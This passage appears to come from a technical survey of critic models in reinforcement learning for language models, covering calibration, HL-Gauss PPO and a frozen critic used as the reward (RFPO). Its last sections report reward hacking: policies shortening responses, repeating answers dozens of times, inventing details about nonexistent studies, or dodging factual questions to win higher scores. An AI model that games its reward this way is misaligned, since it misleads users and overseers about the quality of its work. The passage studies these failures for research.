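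The best evidence for judge scores comes from Wen and colleagues' proof-writing experiment. On a scale from 0 to 1, the critic's prediction for a partial proof differed from the average final score of its continuations by an average of 0.21. Averaging the values at the ends of the group's continuations reduced the error to 0.065. Some of that improvement is automatic, because continuations that had already finished contributed their real scores.

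### How miscalibration skews the advantages

Suppose the policy succeeds on a prompt half the time, but the critic predicts 0.95. At $\lambda = 1$, a success gets an advantage of +0.05 and a failure gets −0.95. The mean squared advantage is

$$0.5\times 0.05^2 + 0.5\times 0.95^2 \approx 0.45,$$

compared with 0.25 for a critic that predicts 0.5. The increase is the square of the critic's error, 0.45². The expected gradient stays the same, as with any valid baseline.

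The update from a single batch can still be very different. Failures get 19 times the weight of successes, so the update mostly lowers the probability of the responses the policy sampled and hardly reinforces the successful ones directly. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reinforcing correct responses tends to concentrate the policy on a few outputs, while penalising wrong ones preserves more variety. The direction of the critic's error may therefore affect exploration.

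Unequal advantages are not proof of miscalibration, however. On a prompt with a success rate of 0.9, a perfect critic gives +0.1 for a success and −0.9 for a failure. If predictions are right on average and a share $p$ of responses succeed, the advantages average zero, so

$$\frac{\text{average size of a failure's advantage}}{\text{average advantage of a success}} = \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The ratio should be 1 only when half the responses succeed.

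### Predicting a distribution over bins

*Start Classifying* trains the critic as a classifier to improve its calibration. The method, HL-Gauss PPO, divides the range of possible values into $m$ bins with centres $z_i$, and the critic assigns each bin a probability $p_i$. A return $y$ becomes a target distribution $q$, a narrow bell curve around $y$. The critic minimises the cross-entropy between the two distributions, and PPO uses only the mean of its prediction:

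$$q_i \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{(z_i-y)^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^m q_i\log p_i, \qquad \hat V(s) = \sum_{i=1}^m p_i z_i.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the width of the curve. If the critic puts 70% of the probability near 1 and 30% near 0, it predicts a value of about 0.7. For mathematics, the researchers used 101 bins from −0.1 to 1.1 and $\sigma = 0.009$, which spreads each target over two or three bins. The extra 0.1 at each end leaves room for the curves around 0 and 1. Like the bounded output described earlier, the bins keep predictions within a fixed range.

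The comparison used checked answers, a 7-billion-parameter model and $\lambda = 1$. All the critic methods had the same policy loss and sampling budget. The table averages results over five mathematics tests, with 256 attempts per problem.

| Method | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO, no critic | 16.0% | 42.3% |
| PPO, squared error | 15.9% | 38.5% |
| PPO, two classes (success or failure) | 15.5% | 45.7% |
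| PPO, whole target in the nearest bin | 14.9% | 43.5% |
| PPO, target split between the two nearest bins | 17.5% | 45.0% |
| HL-Gauss PPO | 18.7% | 48.1% |

HL-Gauss PPO raised average accuracy by 2.9 points over PPO with squared error. The gain was 1.9 points on a second model, 1.7 on mathematics with a code tool, and 2.2 on questions that required searching. These results are good evidence that, with checked rewards, HL-Gauss works better than squared error.

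The reason is less clear. In the main mathematics runs, every return is 0 or 1, so all the critics in the table have nearly the same ideal prediction, the probability of success. Differences in their scores must come from how easily they learn it or from chance, and the published results include only one score per design. The researchers suggest that smoothing makes the critic easier to optimise. But accuracy fell to 17.0% at a smoothing width of 0.012 and to 16.5% at 0.024, both below the 17.5% from splitting the target between two bins, so the case for a smooth curve depends on a single width.

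The researchers also measured calibration on partial responses to AIME 2024 problems, using 256 continuations to estimate each true success rate. HL-Gauss lowered the Brier score from about 0.20 to 0.16 and the ECE from about 0.26 to 0.21. The largest improvement was on partial responses with less than a 50% chance of success, where the Brier score fell from 0.30 to 0.12. An ECE of 0.21 is still too high to read a prediction of 0.7 as a 70% chance.

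The advantages also became more balanced late in training:

| Critic | Training step | Average advantage of a success | Average advantage of a failure | Ratio of sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 30 | +0.78 | −0.10 | 0.13 |
| Squared error | 300 | +0.23 | −0.60 | 2.63 |
| HL-Gauss | 30 | +0.67 | −0.23 | 0.34 |
| HL-Gauss | 300 | +0.46 | −0.47 | 1.02 |

*Start Classifying* treats a ratio near 1 as ideal and states that normalising advantages across the batch does not remove the imbalance. But normalisation subtracts the batch's average advantage, which makes the ratio $p/(1-p)$ whatever the critic predicts. Only errors that differ between prompts or partial responses then affect the policy. The gains therefore more plausibly come from better predictions for individual partial responses than from balance itself.

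HL-Gauss should also work with a judge's binary verdict. For reward-model scores, a developer would have to choose the range of the bins, and the returns would spread over many bins instead of two. The width of the curve could then matter differently, which the researchers did not test.

### A frozen critic in place of the reward

*Unlocking the Critic* relies on the critic's predictions much more heavily. Its method, Reward-Free Policy Optimization (RFPO), trains a critic with ordinary PPO, freezes it and then uses it as both the reward and the baseline. For a response $y$ of length $\ell$, the reward is

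$$\hat r(x,y) = \mathbf{1}\big[\bar V(x,y) - b(\ell) > \tau\big].$$

$\bar V(x,y)$ is the frozen critic's prediction at the last token, and $b(\ell)$ corrects for its tendency to score long responses too low. The researchers fitted the correction and the threshold $\tau$ on 512 responses with checked answers. They set $\tau$ to 0.5215 so that the share of accepted responses matched the share that were correct. The rule agreed with the automatic check on 93.4% of these responses.

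RFPO doesn't check answers during its own training stage, but its critic had already learned from about 563,000 checked responses. After 300 further steps, the 4-billion-parameter policy averaged 41.1% on four tests with RFPO and 41.8% with PPO and checked answers. The starting policy had already scored 40.0%, so even PPO improved it by only 1.8 points. This stage took 281 GPU-hours with RFPO and 388 with PPO. The earlier run that produced both the critic and the starting policy had taken 901 GPU-hours.

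RFPO needs a threshold because a critic can rank responses well without producing usable probabilities. The researchers saved the critic at nine points during training and tested each version on responses from ten policies. In the table, AUROC measures how well the critic ranks correct responses above wrong ones, and precision is, among responses with raw predictions above 0.5215, the share that were correct.

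| Critic's training step | AUROC | Precision at 0.5215 | Best threshold | Predictions outside 0–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.923 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 4% |
| 300 | 0.930 | 0.54 | 1.08 | 56% |
| 600 | 0.935 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 9% |
| 800 (the frozen critic) | 0.960 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 8% |
| 900 | 0.965 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 27% |

Between steps 200 and 300, ranking improved slightly but precision fell from 0.80 to 0.54. This can happen when all the predictions drift upwards. For example, if a critic gives a wrong response 0.3 and a right one 0.7, a threshold of 0.52 separates them. If a later version gives them 0.8 and 1.2, the ranking is the same but the old threshold accepts both. A developer therefore has to fit the threshold on the exact critic in use.

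The best threshold also depends on the policy and the length limit. When the researchers lowered the limit from 5,120 to 4,096 tokens and refitted the rule, the threshold rose to 0.65. During RFPO training, the critic's ranking stayed stable, but the best threshold on the policy's own responses moved between 0.33 and 0.64. The rule at first accepted up to 1 percentage point more responses than were correct, and by step 300 it accepted about 5 points more. Occasionally refitting the threshold on a few freshly checked responses should reduce this drift.

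The same rule would not work on raw reward-model scores, because their level is arbitrary for each prompt. If the scores for one prompt lie around 0 and those for another around 3, a threshold of 2 rejects every response to the first and accepts every response to the second. The rule would be better suited to a critic that predicts a judge's binary verdicts.

### What a policy gains from a frozen critic's errors

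When a frozen critic supplies the reward, its errors change what the policy learns to maximise. Suppose the critic scores a short wrong answer 0.6 and a long wrong answer 0.3. The policy can then gain 0.3 in reward by producing the short wrong answer instead of the long one.

When the researchers used the critic's raw prediction as the reward, responses became 73% shorter within 100 steps, and accuracy on the validation problems fell by 17 points. That run used an earlier critic and policy, but responses also got shorter in a later run with the final pair.

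Correcting for length without applying a threshold changed the direction of the exploitation. In the run with the strongest correction, accuracy on AIME 2026 rose from 21.2% to a peak of 29.2%, above the 25.0% peak of PPO with checked answers, before falling to 16.2%. Responses grew by a third, and by step 250 the average response stated its answer 68 times, up from about twice at the start. The threshold prevents much of this because a response that has passed it gains nothing from a higher score. The policy can still gain by pushing wrong responses just over the threshold, which is consistent with the growing excess of accepted responses.

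RFPO also had no KL penalty to keep the policy near text that the critic could score accurately. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that, for an optimally trained policy, the harm from an imperfect reward grows exponentially as this penalty weakens.

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a policy's apparent improvement in preference training came from exploiting a frozen reward model. They trained small policies with RLOO against Bradley-Terry reward models and used the average score from two larger reward models as the measure of true quality. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in the training score had no matching gain in the quality measure, which levelled off. These runs had no critic, so the exploitation came from the reward alone.

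The policies learned the errors that earned higher scores. One reward model favoured confident details, and policies trained on it invented details about nonexistent studies, laws, towns and other items in 97% to 100% of tests. Another favoured displays of diligence, and policies trained on it left 67% to 98% of factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead. Neither reward model penalised or rewarded agreement with a user's wrong suggestion, and how often policies agreed hardly changed. A critic trained on these scores and then used as the reward in their place would probably teach the same habits, along with any that exploit its own prediction errors.
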